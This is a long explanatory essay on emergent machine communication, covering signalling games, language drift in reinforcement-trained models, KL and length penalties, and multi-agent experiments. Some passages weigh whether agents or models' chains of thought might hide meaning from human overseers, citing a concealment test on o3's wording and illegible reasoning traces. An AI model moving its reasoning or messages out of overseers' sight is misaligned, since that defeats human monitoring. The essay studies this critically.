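# Will AI systems develop new languages of their own when they communicate with each other or with people?

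## What would count as a new machine language

Engineers usually decide in advance what the messages between computer programs will mean. In the field of emergent communication, researchers instead give programs a task and a channel, and the programs develop their own signals through learning. Large language models already start out with English because they learn from human text, but in some experiments they have moved away from it while working with each other. Whether any of this counts as a new language depends on both what the machines did and what we mean by "language".

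In 2017 one of Facebook's experimental negotiating chatbots produced the line "Balls have zero to me to me", with the last two words repeated several more times. The news site ummid.com, in *AI agents can develop languages humans can't understand* (2026), describes a much later experiment in which an instruction that began as a full English sentence shrank over several rounds to "@D8fB", which another agent understood and acted on. The chatbot's line emerged during training, as researchers adjusted its network according to how its deals turned out, while "@D8fB" emerged as agents repeatedly did the same kind of task.

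Neither message is English, but that alone does not make it part of another language. The repetitions in the line about balls would have to carry information, so that a partner who read "to me" five times acted differently from one who read it twice. Even then, the chatbots might have only a code. For "@D8fB" to belong to a language, its parts would need meanings of their own, and the "D" or the "8" would have to appear in other messages, in other combinations, with the same effect.

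### Code, protocol, language, convention, jargon

A code is a mapping from meanings to signals that sender and receiver share. Morse code is a familiar example, although it maps letters rather than meanings, with a dot for E and a dash for T. It is a code but not a language because it has no grammar of its own. An operator can send Welsh as easily as English, and the message follows the grammar of whichever language the operator is spelling.

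A protocol is a code together with rules on who sends what, and when. Air-traffic control has a code of set phrases, in which "roger" means that the pilot has received the last transmission. It also has a rule that pilots must read a landing clearance back, so that the controller can catch mistakes. A pilot who answers the clearance with only "roger" has used the code correctly but broken the protocol. Two machines could work out new rules for taking turns without inventing any new signals.

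A language, as the word is used here, is a code whose parts combine by rules, so that its users can express and understand new messages. Pidgins, the makeshift languages that people without a common tongue put together for trade or work, are near the lower limit, and they pass. Tok Pisin, now a national language of Papua New Guinea, began as one. Its phrase "gras bilong fes", grass of the face, means a beard, and anyone who knows that "pisin" means bird can guess what "gras bilong pisin" is. (It is feathers.)

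Many machine codes fail this test even though they work very well. In *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog* (2017), two agents played a question-and-answer game about objects with properties such as shape and colour. They always invented a code that solved the game almost perfectly. But when the vocabulary was large enough, the answering agent ignored the questions and gave every object its own symbol. With ten shapes and ten colours, such a code needs a hundred symbols, while a language could describe the same objects with twenty words. The code also has no symbol for an object the agents have never seen. The agents in *Emergence of Grounded Compositional Language in Multi-Agent Populations* (2017) did better. They generally used separate symbols for places, actions and other agents, and sometimes left out a word that was clear from context, much as people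 do.

*GlossoGen* (Stengel-Eskin, Sander and colleagues, 2026), which describes the experiment behind "@D8fB", reports that the codes of its language-model agents were compositional, meaning that the sense of a message follows from its parts and their order. It also reports that the codes were morphologically productive, meaning that the agents could build new words from existing pieces. If the paper is right, the agents had a language and not just a list of abbreviations, though a single string isn't enough to show this. Researchers also have no agreed measure. A survey of the field, *Emergent language*, found many measures in use and unsolved problems in comparing results.

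Convention is a broader notion, a practice that holds in a group because each member expects the others to follow it. A convention need not carry a message; driving on the right, for example, does not. Most philosophers have held that conventions require a group. *Convention for One* (2026) disputes this, arguing that a single person can settle on arbitrary habits that coordinate past and future selves. If so, a model that writes notes to itself could develop conventions without a partner.

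Jargon gives local meanings to words of an existing language and keeps that language's grammar. In many offices, "let's take this offline" means that two people should talk after the meeting. A newcomer knows every word but may still misunderstand the sentence. Some of what newspapers called a new machine language in September 2026 is jargon. Fernández de Lis (2026), in *AI agents invent their own language to shut humans out*, writes that in a simulated world of GPT agents "clean null", two English words in the usual English order, came to mean the verified absence of a signal.

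### New, spontaneous, opaque, hidden

That headline says that the agents invented a language "to shut humans out". A day later, Euronews' *AI chatbots developed a secret language that baffled humans, study says* (2026) covered the same experiment, by the company Emergence, and the summary below its headline mentioned shorthand and new word meanings. Together, the headlines suggest that the agents' code is new, that nobody asked for it, that people cannot read it and that it is meant to hide something. Each claim needs its own evidence, because each can be true without the others.

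A language can be new, spontaneous, unintelligible to outsiders or meant to keep secrets without having the other three properties. Esperanto was new in 1887, but L. L. Zamenhof designed it deliberately, published its grammar and wanted everyone to read it. Two bilingual colleagues may switch to Spanish spontaneously over lunch, but Spanish is old, millions of people understand it, and the pair may have nothing to hide. Listeners can't understand the screech of a fax machine, but engineers designed it decades ago and published the standard. Children use pig Latin to keep secrets from adults, but it is old and the adults can understand it.

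Machine cases mix these properties. The Kempner Institute's workshop *Invented, Constructed, and Emergent Languages in Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) covered both codes that agents create deliberately and codes that evolve spontaneously. Published experiments often involve the deliberate kind. In *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models* (2026), researchers told GPT agents to develop an efficient language for describing pictures. With descriptions ten characters long, the agents reached an accuracy of 0.89 on a set of flags, against 0.79 in natural language. They coined many new words, and a receiver model that did not know about the efficient language had trouble interpreting them. The code was therefore new and hard for that model to read, but the agents had developed it on request. The test does not show how well a person would have understood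 it. In *When LLMs Develop Languages*, models also work from a request, creating compact symbol systems for their own reasoning without regard for human readers. They keep the systems that give correct answers in fewer tokens, the units of text that a model processes.

"Spontaneous" here means that people neither designed nor requested a code, nor directly rewarded its use, though they did build the setting. Schmidt Sciences' *AI Agents Evolve Their Own Languages* (2026) describes a task in which a stranger and a distant doctor must save a sick alien, whose condition worsens if they take too long to communicate. Nobody tells the agents to abbreviate, but the experimenters designed the task to penalize long messages, and a sceptic could fairly say that this partly amounts to a request to abbreviate.

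Opacity is a matter of degree, and it depends on the reader and their tools. "Clean null" puzzles someone who sees it once, but probably not someone who has read fifty messages containing it. *Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication* found that machine translation could translate agents' codes, including some that were hard to interpret directly, without any examples of messages paired with their meanings.

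Hiding requires intent, which a high share of unreadable messages does not establish. "@D8fB" would be a poor disguise, since anyone who sees it knows at once that something is missing, and ordinary wording hides more. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Signaling* notes that people whose identity puts them at risk can use the ambiguity of normal language so that only those with a shared background catch the second meaning. Evidence that agents meant to conceal something would have to come from elsewhere, such as agents switching to a code only when they have reason to think someone is watching.

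Reports also describe some codes as hybrid, which can refer to what a code is made of or to who made it. A sentence such as "send @D8fB to the second team" would be hybrid in the first sense because it mixes English with a machine-made element, even if no person helped create it. A term like "clean null" contains only English words, but it would become hybrid in the second sense if the engineers who supervised the agents adopted it, narrowed its meaning and used it in their own instructions. The researchers at Schmidt Sciences want people to be able to step in for an agent when necessary, and joint authorship probably helps with that more than including some English words does.

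### Lewis's signalling game

In *Convention* (1969), David Lewis argued that a group can settle on one code when others would do, without ever making an agreement. He was answering W. V. Quine and Morton White, who had doubted that convention explained anything about language. They argued that conventions are agreements, and that people would have needed some language to make the first one. Lewis replied that a convention requires only a coordination problem, in which people do well if their choices fit together and more than one combination would work. When a phone call breaks off, for example, one person must call back while the other waits, and it matters little which.

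The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) sets out the full definition of a convention. A regularity in a group's behaviour is a convention if everyone conforms to it, everyone expects the others to conform, and everyone has roughly the same preferences about the possible outcomes. Everyone must also prefer that all conform so long as all but one do, and there must be an alternative regularity for which they would have had the same preference. All of this must be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. The common knowledge condition has been criticised even as applied to humans, and it fits a small neural network badly.

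The signalling game applies the idea to messages. A sender sees the state of the world and sends a signal. A receiver sees only the signal and acts. Each state has one right act, and both players gain if the receiver performs it. The lanterns of the American Revolution are an example, slightly simplified here. A sexton sees whether British troops are leaving by land or by sea, which are equally likely, and hangs one or two lanterns in a church tower. A rider sees the lanterns and warns the countryside.

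| | Troops leave by land | Troops leave by sea | Warning is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| First perfect code | one lantern, rider warns of land | two lanterns, rider warns of sea | always |
| Second perfect code | two lanterns, rider warns of land | one lantern, rider warns of sea | always |
| A failed code | one lantern, rider warns of land | one lantern, rider warns of land | half the time |

The sexton has four possible rules: one lantern for land and two for sea, the reverse, always one, or always two. The rider also has four, which makes sixteen pairings. Two pairings always succeed, and two always fail because the sexton follows one successful code and the rider follows the other. The remaining twelve succeed half the time. The failed code in the table can persist because neither player can fix it alone. A second lantern makes no difference if the rider always warns of land, and the rider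 learns nothing from lanterns that never vary.

With a third state, a third signal and a third act, there are 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 perfect codes, because the sender can attach any of three signals to the first state, either of the remaining two to the second, and the last one to the third. Listing the signals for states 1, 2 and 3 in order, the codes are ABC, ACB, BAC, BCA, CAB and CBA. All succeed every time, so none is better than another. There are also new ways to get stuck. For example, the sender might use A for both state 1 and state 2, while the receiver answers A with the act for state 1 and answers both B and C with the act for state 3. They then succeed two times in three, and neither can improve on that by changing only their own strategy.

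Players can reach a perfect code without understanding anything. In one model, the sender has an urn for each state, with one ball for each signal, and the receiver has an urn for each signal, with one ball for each act. Each player draws a ball from the relevant urn, does what it indicates and puts it back, adding another of the same kind if the act was right. The first success is luck, but it makes the players more likely to repeat the choices that led to it. With two equally likely states, this procedure always approaches one of the perfect codes, but with three or more it can settle into a code that works only some of the time. Because of results like these, philosophers such as Huttegger (2007), in *Evolution and the Explanation of Meaning*, use signalling games to explain where meaning comes from.

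According to Brian Skyrms, whose work on evolutionary models is discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, chance determines which perfect code wins. Lewis gave more weight to salience, because people choose the option that stands out, often one with a precedent. Each may be right about a different kind of machine. A blank network has no precedents, whereas a language model has already learned English, which is a highly salient code. A language model can also discuss a convention before adopting it, which Quine thought impossible for the first speakers. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues gave their agents a "postmortem" stage for such discussion and found it essential to the new codes.

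Perfect codes are equally good only when all signals take the same effort to send. When some signals are longer than others, the best code uses the shortest signal for the most frequent state, as Morse code uses a single dot for E, the most common letter in English.

### How a system's messages change

Reinforcement learning from scratch is the urn procedure with a neural network in place of the urns. The network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, start out random, so its first signals mean nothing. The agents try something, and training adjusts the weights to make rewarded behaviour more likely. In *From Grunts to Grammar* (2025), for example, agents with only partial knowledge of the grid world they share have to coordinate to pick up valuable targets. Such a system starts with no English, so any resemblance to human language has to come from the task or from the way the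 network is built.

Reinforcement learning can also start from a model already trained on human text to predict what a person would write next. A reward for results then adjusts the same weights. In *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), the paper behind the chatbots, Facebook's researchers found that their agents negotiated much better when they tried to achieve their goals instead of maximizing likelihood, the probability that a person would have used those words. The researchers also hoped to make the agents' language more varied "without diverging from human language". Divergence was a risk because, when the reward depends only on results, a strange phrase earns as much as a fluent one that gets the same result. The gradual departure from human language that can follow is called language drift, and a penalty for unlikely English can limit it.

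In-context adaptation can change how a language model writes without changing its weights. The model produces each message from the text in front of it, which in a repeated task includes the earlier rounds. If "the left side has turned blue" becomes "left blue" in round three and the partner still does the right thing, both models then read the short form and tend to continue in the same style. By round ten, two characters may be enough. This change needs no training run, and it disappears when the transcript is deleted, unless the agents kept notes or passed the code on. Passing it on seems to be easy. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues found that newcomers learned a code from usage alone, and that weaker models could learn one even though inventing it took stronger ones. Developers could also make the change permanent without intending to. If they train a later model on transcripts full of such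 shorthand, the code may become part of its weights, and deleting the transcripts will no longer remove it.

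## The argument that optimisation will produce new codes

When developers reward machines for results and ignore their wording, it seems natural to expect the wording to change. That expectation rests on four premises:

1. The reward depends on success at the task, not on resemblance to human language.
2. Some other code does at least as well on that reward.
3. Learning can find such a code, and both sender and receiver can settle on it.
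4. No anchor holds the system to human language, such as a penalty for odd wording or a partner who understands nothing else.

If all four hold, the conclusion runs, a new code will arise without anyone designing it.

The argument's conclusion is slightly stronger than its premises support. If English and a rival code earn exactly the same reward, the system may drift into the rival code or stay with English. Sullivan and Koller (2026) prove in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* that rewarding a language model only for a correct final answer permits drift of any size, but they add that such training does not by itself cause drift. For the conclusion to follow, the rival code must be better than English, or something else must keep the system drifting.

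Each of the following cases, from small networks to the language-model agents of 2026, tests these four premises. Where agents kept using English, at least one premise should be false. If all four held and agents still kept using English, the argument is weaker than it seems.

People often add that nobody will be able to read the new code, or that machines will use it to hide something. Neither claim follows from the premises, so each needs its own evidence. *Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought* (1a3orn, 2025) lists six possible causes of strange reasoning text, including a more efficient language, aimless drift and habits that happened to accompany success. It also lists deliberate concealment, which 1a3orn finds hard to believe. On science puzzles, OpenAI's model o3 used the word "marinade" 8,344 times as often as human writers do. On alignment puzzles, where there was more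 reason to expect a human check, it used the word 6,943 times as often. If the word were meant to hide something, it should have been more common on the alignment puzzles. This comparison is the right kind of test for concealment, but it covers only one word.

### Reward, length and human usage

A developer can combine the pressures on a system in one quantity and train the system to make it as large as possible:

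*expected reward − λ × message length − β × divergence from human usage*

Suppose one warehouse robot tells another what to fetch. The expected reward is the average score over many rounds, with one point each time the right item arrives. λ (lambda) is the penalty for each character in the message. At λ = 0, the sender can use long messages without penalty. "Blue box on the top shelf" has 25 characters, counting spaces, so its penalty is 25λ, while the penalty for a code such as "k4" is 2λ.

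β (beta) is the price of departing from human usage. To measure the departure, researchers typically keep an unchanged copy of the original language model as a stand-in for human writers. The usual measure, the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence, takes the trained model's probability for a message, divides it by the original model's, and averages the logarithm of that ratio over the messages the trained model sends. If the robot always uses the same message in a given situation, this comes down to how surprising the message would be from a person, and each halving of the probability adds one bit. Say a person would write "blue box on the top shelf" one time in 16, which is four bits, and "k4" about one time in a million, which is 20. If the receiver understands both equally well, switching to "k4" saves 23λ and costs an extra 16β. The switch pays only if β is less than about 1.4 times λ.

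Real training recipes contain these terms. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) used the β term to keep a model close to the one it started from. Its reward came from a model of human judgements, so premise 1 did not hold there either. *Optima* (Chen, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) trained pairs of agents on all three parts at once: success at the task, a penalty for tokens, and a bonus for text that was likely under the original model. In one question-answering task, each agent held part of the evidence. Untrained agents that debated in ordinary language used about 544 tokens and scored 25.9 out of 100. With the anchor still in place, the best trained pair used about 55 tokens, roughly a tenth as many, and scored 74.2.

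### Three settings of β and λ

When β is large, the messages keep at least the form of human language. *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (2020) found that penalties of this kind limited drift in both grammar and meaning. But the penalty only discourages changes that affect the unchanged model's score. If that model scores a sentence without any information about the shelf, the robot can write "red jar on the low shelf" whenever it means the blue box on the top one, without being penalised. Something similar happened in a translation game in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (2019), where a reward for likely English reduced the drift somewhat but did not keep the words attached to their meanings. Tying the messages to pictures worked better.

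When β and λ are both zero, every code that completes the task earns the same reward. "Blue box on the top shelf" scores the same as "k4", "m9" or a much longer description. Small accidents of training can then add up to drift in no particular direction. 1a3orn compares this to the speech of people isolated on an island for four centuries, which changes without necessarily becoming better suited to the island.

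If the drift is aimless, separate training runs should drift in different directions, and Sullivan and Koller found signs of this. They trained copies of three small language models on school mathematics problems, teaching some to imitate worked solutions and rewarding others only for correct answers. Other models then tried to guess each answer from part of the written reasoning, without seeing the question. For Llama and Gemma, the reasoning was harder to follow after reward training than after imitation. Copies of the same model from separate reward runs were also worse at following one another's reasoning. The third model, Qwen, hardly drifted. It could already solve about 61 per cent of the problems before training and solved 79 per cent afterwards, whereas Llama went from 8 per cent to 23 per cent.

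Sullivan and Koller infer that drift is a by-product of learning to do something new. Qwen mostly had to learn to stop after giving its answer, and it could do that without changing how it wrote. Three models and one set of problems are weak evidence for a general rule, but the rule explains why β = 0 does not always lead to strange text.

When β is zero and λ is positive, shorter codes get a higher reward, so the rival code in premise 2 is now better than English, not just as good. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) argues for this combination, a plain length penalty with no KL term, where a program can check the answers. How large λ must be is a separate question. In *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models*, GPT invented words for up to 64 per cent of its descriptions when the researchers allowed it only one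 word per picture. These included "Surfdog" and "Laptopcat", which are easy for an English speaker to understand. With two words per picture, GPT's inventions almost disappeared, and Qwen invented no words even when limited to one.

Whether developers keep β above zero depends partly on what they lose by doing so. Sullivan and Koller prove that any cap on drift also caps the reward a model can reach, and conclude that keeping reasoning readable at the frontier will reduce performance. The proof supports a weaker conclusion, because they measure drift by how poorly a model predicts what people would write, including their wrong answers. By this measure, a model that never makes human mistakes has drifted infinitely far, even if it writes flawless English. Sullivan and Koller anticipate this objection. They argue that if a model gave the usual human reasoning on a problem people get wrong,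 and then the right answer, it would have to be using the words in a new sense. But the model could also give better reasoning using the words in their old sense, as a mathematician with a new proof does.

Experimental evidence on whether the KL penalty hurts performance is mixed. *APO* (2025) found that a model trained without the penalty did better on a test of mathematical reasoning but consistently worse on general benchmarks, because it lost some of its earlier knowledge. A developer who sells a general-purpose model therefore has a reason other than readability to keep the penalty.

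### What a short code saves and what it costs

Suppose the warehouse has boxes, jars, bags and tins, each in four colours and on four shelves. That makes 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 situations, which we assume are equally likely. Six yes-or-no answers can identify any one of them, since 2⁶ = 64, so a message has to carry six bits. With 26 letters and ten digits, one symbol can distinguish only 36 situations, but two can distinguish 36 × 36 = 1,296. The English description takes about 25 characters, so a two-symbol code saves about 23, or 92 per cent.

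The robots first have to agree on the code. If they share English, the sender can write out the whole list, with each description beside its two characters. That takes 64 × 27 = 1,728 characters. The code saves 23 characters per message, so the total saving exceeds the length of the list on the 76th message. Robots with no common language have to use trial and error, and a receiver that guesses at random is right one time in 64. A robot that joins later needs the list too, which takes another 1,728 characters.

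Then somebody leaves a blue box on the floor. In English, a robot can say "blue box on the floor" and the others will understand immediately. The code has 1,232 unused combinations, but the robots would first have to agree on what one of them means, using English or more trial and error.

Errors are also harder to repair in a code. A reader can still understand "Blue bpx on the top shelf". But with 64 codes and only 36 possible first symbols, some codes must begin alike, and a single wrong character can turn one valid message into another. The receiver then fetches the wrong thing without knowing it. A third character can serve as a check, like the last digit of a bank card number, and catch any single wrong character.

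The robots could instead use the third character so that each message has one symbol for colour, one for container and one for shelf. A newcomer would then learn 12 symbols instead of 64 codes, and a new symbol for the floor would work with every colour and container. That makes this code a small language rather than a list like the two-character version. A list suits two robots that will do the same job ten thousand times and never communicate with anyone else, but a stranger with one question would need less effort to use English than to learn either code.

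### What human languages do under similar pressure

A code with messages of different lengths can save even more. The robots could use a single character for each of 35 situations and two characters for each of the other 29. The two-character messages would all start with the 36th symbol, so that no message is the beginning of another. The most common situations should get the shortest messages, as the most common letters do in Morse code.

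Human vocabularies follow a similar pattern. In 1935 the linguist George Kingsley Zipf pointed out that frequent words tend to be short, now known as Zipf's law of abbreviation. *Revisiting the Optimality of Word Lengths* (2023) shows that if speakers want to keep messages short, as Zipf assumed, a word's ideal length is roughly −log *p*, where *p* is the word's frequency and the base of the logarithm is the number of symbols. With 36 symbols, a meaning that comes up once in 36 messages gets one character, and one that comes up once in 1,296 gets two. *Direct and indirect evidence of compression of word lengths* (Petrini, Casas-i-Muñoz and colleagues, 2023) found that the law also holds for the duration of spoken words, in 46 languages from 14 families. But no language reaches the ideal. *How (Non-)Optimal is the Lexicon?* (2021) points out that words also have to follow a language's rules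 for sounds and word-building.

The tendency for common words to be short does not by itself prove that people shorten words to save effort. Someone typing at random, including the space bar, also produces short "words" more often than long ones. To test the effort explanation, Kanwal, Smith and colleagues taught 124 people names for two alien plants (*Zipf's Law of Abbreviation and the Principle of Least Effort*, 2017). One plant appeared three times as often as the other. Each had a long name, "zopekil" or "zopudon", and both could also be called "zop". In one condition, pairs of players sent names to each other, each letter took 1.2 seconds to send, and the fastest and most accurate pair won a bonus. Most of these pairs came to use "zop" for the common plant and the long name for the rare one. Players who only had to be accurate kept both long names. Those who only had to be quick called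 both plants "zop", so the name did not show which plant they meant.

The result supports the idea behind λ, but only when combined with a reward for being understood. It also shows how an early accident can last. About a third of the players under both pressures did not reach the best arrangement, and some gave the short name to the rare plant. Kanwal and colleagues suspect that once a pair started using "zop" that way, changing it would have caused too many mistakes.

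The linguist Simon Kirby has studied where the structure of language comes from, whereas Zipf's law is about length. *Culture and biology in the origins of linguistic structure* (Kirby, 2017) reviews two decades of work on iterated learning, in which each learner picks up a language from the output of an earlier learner. In one experiment, the first person in each of four chains learned random names for half of 27 scenes with moving coloured shapes, then had to name all 27. The next person learned from those answers, and so on for ten generations. The languages became much easier to learn, but mostly because they lost words, and one ended up with only two words for all 27 scenes.

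In a later experiment, each generation was a pair of people who had to use the language to identify shapes with different textures. This time the languages developed parts, for example a beginning for the shape and an ending for the texture. When the same pair stayed throughout, the words remained a largely arbitrary list. Kirby concludes that structure needs both newcomers, who cannot learn an endless list, and communication, which fails when words are too vague. The participants already spoke structured languages, but simulated learners with only a general preference for simplicity produced the same pattern. For the warehouse, this suggests that two robots left alone will keep their list of 64 codes, and that they will move towards the 12 symbols if new robots keep arriving.

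In a machine version of the experiment, *Searching for Structure* (2024), language models started from random made-up words and passed them on through six chains of eight generations. In one vocabulary from these simulations, words for two objects end in "pepi" and words for three end in "pitite". Iterated learning can also keep a model's language close to human language. In *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020) repeatedly copied a model that knew human language, trained the copy on a task, and had the original imitate the copy's messages. This reduced language drift and improved success at the task, so limiting drift need not reduce reward.

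The comparison with people is weakest where it depends on effort and memory. Galke and Raviv (2024), in *Learning and communication pressures in neural networks*, point out that a long message takes a network no effort, and agents trained from scratch do not always shorten theirs. Networks can also memorise unstructured lists that a person could not, and they have no children who must learn the code afresh. Researchers who want structured codes get them most reliably by periodically resetting some of the agents' weights, so that part of the group has to learn again. Language models tend to give longer answers because the human raters who helped to train them tended to reward length. Kouwenhoven, Peeperkorn and colleagues (2025), in *Shaping Shared Languages*, contrast this tendency with people's preference for short answers. For machines, then, λ usually has to come from outside, through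 a developer's penalty or a limit on message length. The comparison is better for structure, since Galke and Raviv report that small networks and GPT-3, like people, learned structured artificial languages better than unstructured ones.

### Objections in principle

Premise 3 may be harder to satisfy than it sounds. Even if the robots use only 64 particular two-character strings, they can assign them to the 64 situations in about 10⁸⁹ ways. All of these codes are equally good, and two robots that choose independently will almost certainly choose different ones. But robots that work together do not choose independently, and early successes can settle which code they use, as in a signalling game. Similar models also have a head start. In the vision-language experiments, they could partly understand codes that each had made up separately, and did so better than pairs of different models. The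 objection still applies to machines that learn apart, since Sullivan and Koller's separately trained copies became harder for one another to follow. New codes should therefore be shared only by agents that trained or worked together, and be hard for people and other machines to understand.

Another objection is that a model trained on human text already shares a rich code with every partner it is likely to meet. In a reply to a reader, 1a3orn asks why a model would attach secret meanings to the choice between a "robust" plan and a "reasonable" one, when English already gives the two words different meanings. Sullivan and Koller discuss RL's Razor, the hypothesis that reinforcement learning tends to find the solution closest to the model's starting point. If that is right, English has a large advantage even when β is zero.

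Still, a shared language also makes it easier to leave that language. The robots can explain a new code in English, or shorten their messages so gradually that each version is clear from the one before. Kanwal and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which people first called an abstract figure an "upsidedown martini glass in a wire stand" and eventually called it "martini". They could shorten the phrase because they both knew English and could rely on what they had already said. But "martini" is still an English word. The objection does not rule out new codes, but it suggests that language models will produce jargon and abbreviations more often than something unrelated to any human language.

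The commercial objection is that an unreadable system will lose customers. Some users do complain, and Sullivan and Koller mention online translators for "Claudish", the house style of Anthropic's Claude models. One of them turns "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land" into "Only owners can merge". But this pressure works mainly on the text that customers read. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* found that several models, including DeepSeek's R1, often produced nonsensical phrases and random words in their reasoning and then gave perfectly coherent final answers. Customers may not see the messages between agents either. A company that wants to read such text can train for readability separately, as DeepSeek did when it found one of its models mixing English and Chinese in its reasoning. It added a term to the training reward that favoured a single language,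 and accepted slightly worse performance.

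## Agents that learn to signal while acting in simulated worlds

Agents that learn from scratch in simulated worlds don't start with English, and nothing ties them to it, so the fourth premise holds automatically. The first premise also holds in most of the experiments, because the reward depends on the task. The remaining questions are whether a code helps and whether the agents can learn one. They can also move, look around and push each other, which sometimes works as well as sending a message.

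### The prisoners and the light switch

In *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Foerster, Assael and colleagues (2016) based one of their tests on a riddle about a hundred prisoners kept in separate cells. Each day the warden picks a prisoner at random, possibly one he has picked before, and takes him to a room with a light bulb and a switch. The prisoner sees whether the light is on and may flip the switch. He may also announce that every prisoner has now been in the room. They all go free if he is right and die if he is wrong. The prisoners can agree on a plan before the first day, but after that they can communicate only through the bulb.

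The networks played versions of the game with three or four prisoners and no planning meeting. A correct announcement earned one point and a wrong one lost one. The game stopped after six days with three prisoners and ten days with four. Even with four prisoners, a single prisoner has 4⁸⁸⁵⁷² possible strategies, a number with more than 53,000 digits.

One of the two training methods worked much like the urn procedure, treating a message as another action to try. As with the sexton and the rider, a useful signal brings no reward until the receiver knows what to do with it. Foerster and colleagues illustrate this with a small game. The sender and the receiver each see a separate digit, 0 or 1, and the receiver has to press one of two buttons. The right button depends on both digits. At the start the receiver's choice has nothing to do with the message, so whatever the sender transmits, the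 pair is as likely to gain a point as to lose one. Both messages average zero points, and training does not push the sender towards either.

The other method joined the networks together during training. The sender produced a number on a continuous scale, instead of setting the switch to on or off, and this number went straight into the receiver's network. The training program calculated how much a slight change in the number would have changed the receiver's error. It passed this rate of change, called the gradient, back through the channel and used it to adjust the sender's weights. In the button game, unlike the points, the gradients do not cancel out, because they also depend on what the receiver saw and pressed. After training, the researchers removed the connection and rounded each number to on or off.

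A program with access to both networks worked out how the sender should change its message. This is a great deal of help, since two people inventing a code find out only whether it worked. An engineer training a fleet of robots in a simulator can use the same method, but it isn't available to two companies' agents that meet for the first time.

With three prisoners, both methods found a perfect strategy within 5,000 training episodes. The gradient method found it much faster when all the prisoners used copies of one network. That method with copied networks also did best with four prisoners, while separate networks learning by trial and error did no better than agents without a switch. Copying one network to every prisoner helps because sender and receiver then change together. An earlier paper on the riddle, *Learning to Communicate to Solve Riddles with Deep Distributed Recurrent Q-Networks*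 (2016), had also relied on shared weights. In the later work, the researchers also added random noise to the channel and found that it was essential. The noise hid small differences between numbers and pushed the messages towards two extremes, so the rounding did little damage.

People could read the code that agents developed for three prisoners. After the second day, a prisoner who enters the room needs to know only whether one or two prisoners have been there, because a third would already have ended the game. The switch's two positions stood for those two cases. In another test, two agents each saw a handwritten digit and had to guess the other's from a series of on-off signals. Four signals allow 2⁴ = 16 combinations, enough for ten digits. Agents trained with gradients found a binary code of this kind, while agents that learned by trial and error failed.

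### A world of landmarks

The agents in *Emergence of Grounded Compositional Language in Multi-Agent Populations* moved around a flat surface with coloured landmarks, and each had a private goal, such as getting a particular agent to go to a landmark or look at it. If the blue agent's goal was for the red agent to go to the green landmark, only the blue agent had that information. At each step an agent could send one of 20 symbols, which had no meaning at first, or stay silent. All the agents were copies of one network and shared one reward.

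Here too, gradients passed through the communication channel, and they also passed through the simulated physics. The training program could therefore calculate how a slightly different symbol early on would have changed where the agents ended up. On new trials, the agents scored −0.39 with the channel and −0.92 without it (higher is better).

The researchers also rewarded the agents for using few symbols. Each time an agent sent a symbol, the group's reward changed by roughly the logarithm of that symbol's share of past use. A symbol with half of past use lowered the reward by about 0.7 (ln 0.5 ≈ −0.7), while one with a hundredth of it lowered the reward by about 4.6. Popular symbols therefore became more popular and rare ones died out. Setting a smaller maximum number of symbols had worked badly, because training got stuck with different concepts sharing a symbol. A further reward depended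 on how well the agents' networks could predict one another's goals, which favoured clear messages.

In worlds with two agents, the symbol for "go to" typically came before the symbol for the landmark's colour. This order saved time because the other agent could set off towards the middle of the landmarks on receiving "go to", then turn to the right one when the colour arrived. The time saved explains this grammar-like order without any grammatical rule. With three agents, the symbols came in no fixed order and each contributed its meaning independently. The code still passes a generous version of the test for a language, since the agents combined an action, a landmark and an addressee, but the only rule was to add the meanings together.

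When the researchers removed the symbols but let the agents see where others were looking, the agents began to point by gazing at the landmark. When the agents couldn't see each other's gaze, the one with the goal moved to the landmark to lead the other there. If the other agent could neither see nor hear, its partner pushed it to the target.

OpenAI's *Learning to communicate* (2017) credits the shared language to "careful experiment design" and describes several codes the researchers did not want. Some agents repeated a single symbol and conveyed meaning through the pauses, like Morse code. The researchers stopped this with a small penalty for each symbol and a preference for finishing quickly. Other agents packed a whole order, such as "red agent, go to blue landmark", into one word, which the researchers fixed by rewarding the use of popular symbols. Others identified landmarks by position,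 such as "top-most" or "left-most". When the researchers gave each agent its own randomly rotated view of the world, the agents switched to colours.

OpenAI acknowledges that the one-word orders were useful to the agents. Its researchers discouraged them because the vocabulary would have to grow exponentially with the length of the sentences it replaced, and because they wanted a language that people could interpret. Reward for the task was enough to produce codes, but the researchers had to add other rewards and restrictions to get this language, and they chose these after seeing what else the agents came up with.

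### Foragers with separate networks

The foraging agents of 2025, which share a grid world and coordinate to pick up valuable targets, had much less help. Each had its own network, no gradients passed between them, and they learned both their messages and their movements by trial and error. Separate networks that learned this way had failed with four prisoners in 2016. The foragers succeeded, though in one game three agents needed around a billion steps before their behaviour began to settle.

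The researchers looked for compositionality and four other properties of human language. Arbitrariness means that different groups can use different signals for the same thing. Interchangeability means that an agent can understand the messages it sends. Displacement means that agents can refer to things that are out of sight, in the past or in the future. Cultural transmission means that a code spreads through a community, here to agents that never trained together.

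Interchangeability turned out to depend on how many partners an agent had:

| Training | Success with another agent | Success with a copy of itself | Similarity of messages (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents, paired only with each other | 98.7% | 6.5% | 0.22 |
| Two agents, also paired with copies of themselves | 96.8% | 96.8% | 0.60 |
| Three agents, paired with one another | 97.7% | 94.4% | 0.53 |

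The first pair worked together almost perfectly, but each agent sent messages in its own code and understood only the other's. A third agent makes this arrangement harder to keep up, because it has to understand both of the others, which is easier if they send similar messages. Practice with a copy of itself has a similar effect, because the agent must then understand its own messages.

The researchers also arranged 15 agents in a ring and trained each one only with its two neighbours. When the agents also practised with copies of themselves, they could cooperate somewhat with agents further round the ring, though less well as the distance grew. Similarly, people in neighbouring villages often understand each other's dialects, while people at opposite ends of a valley may not.

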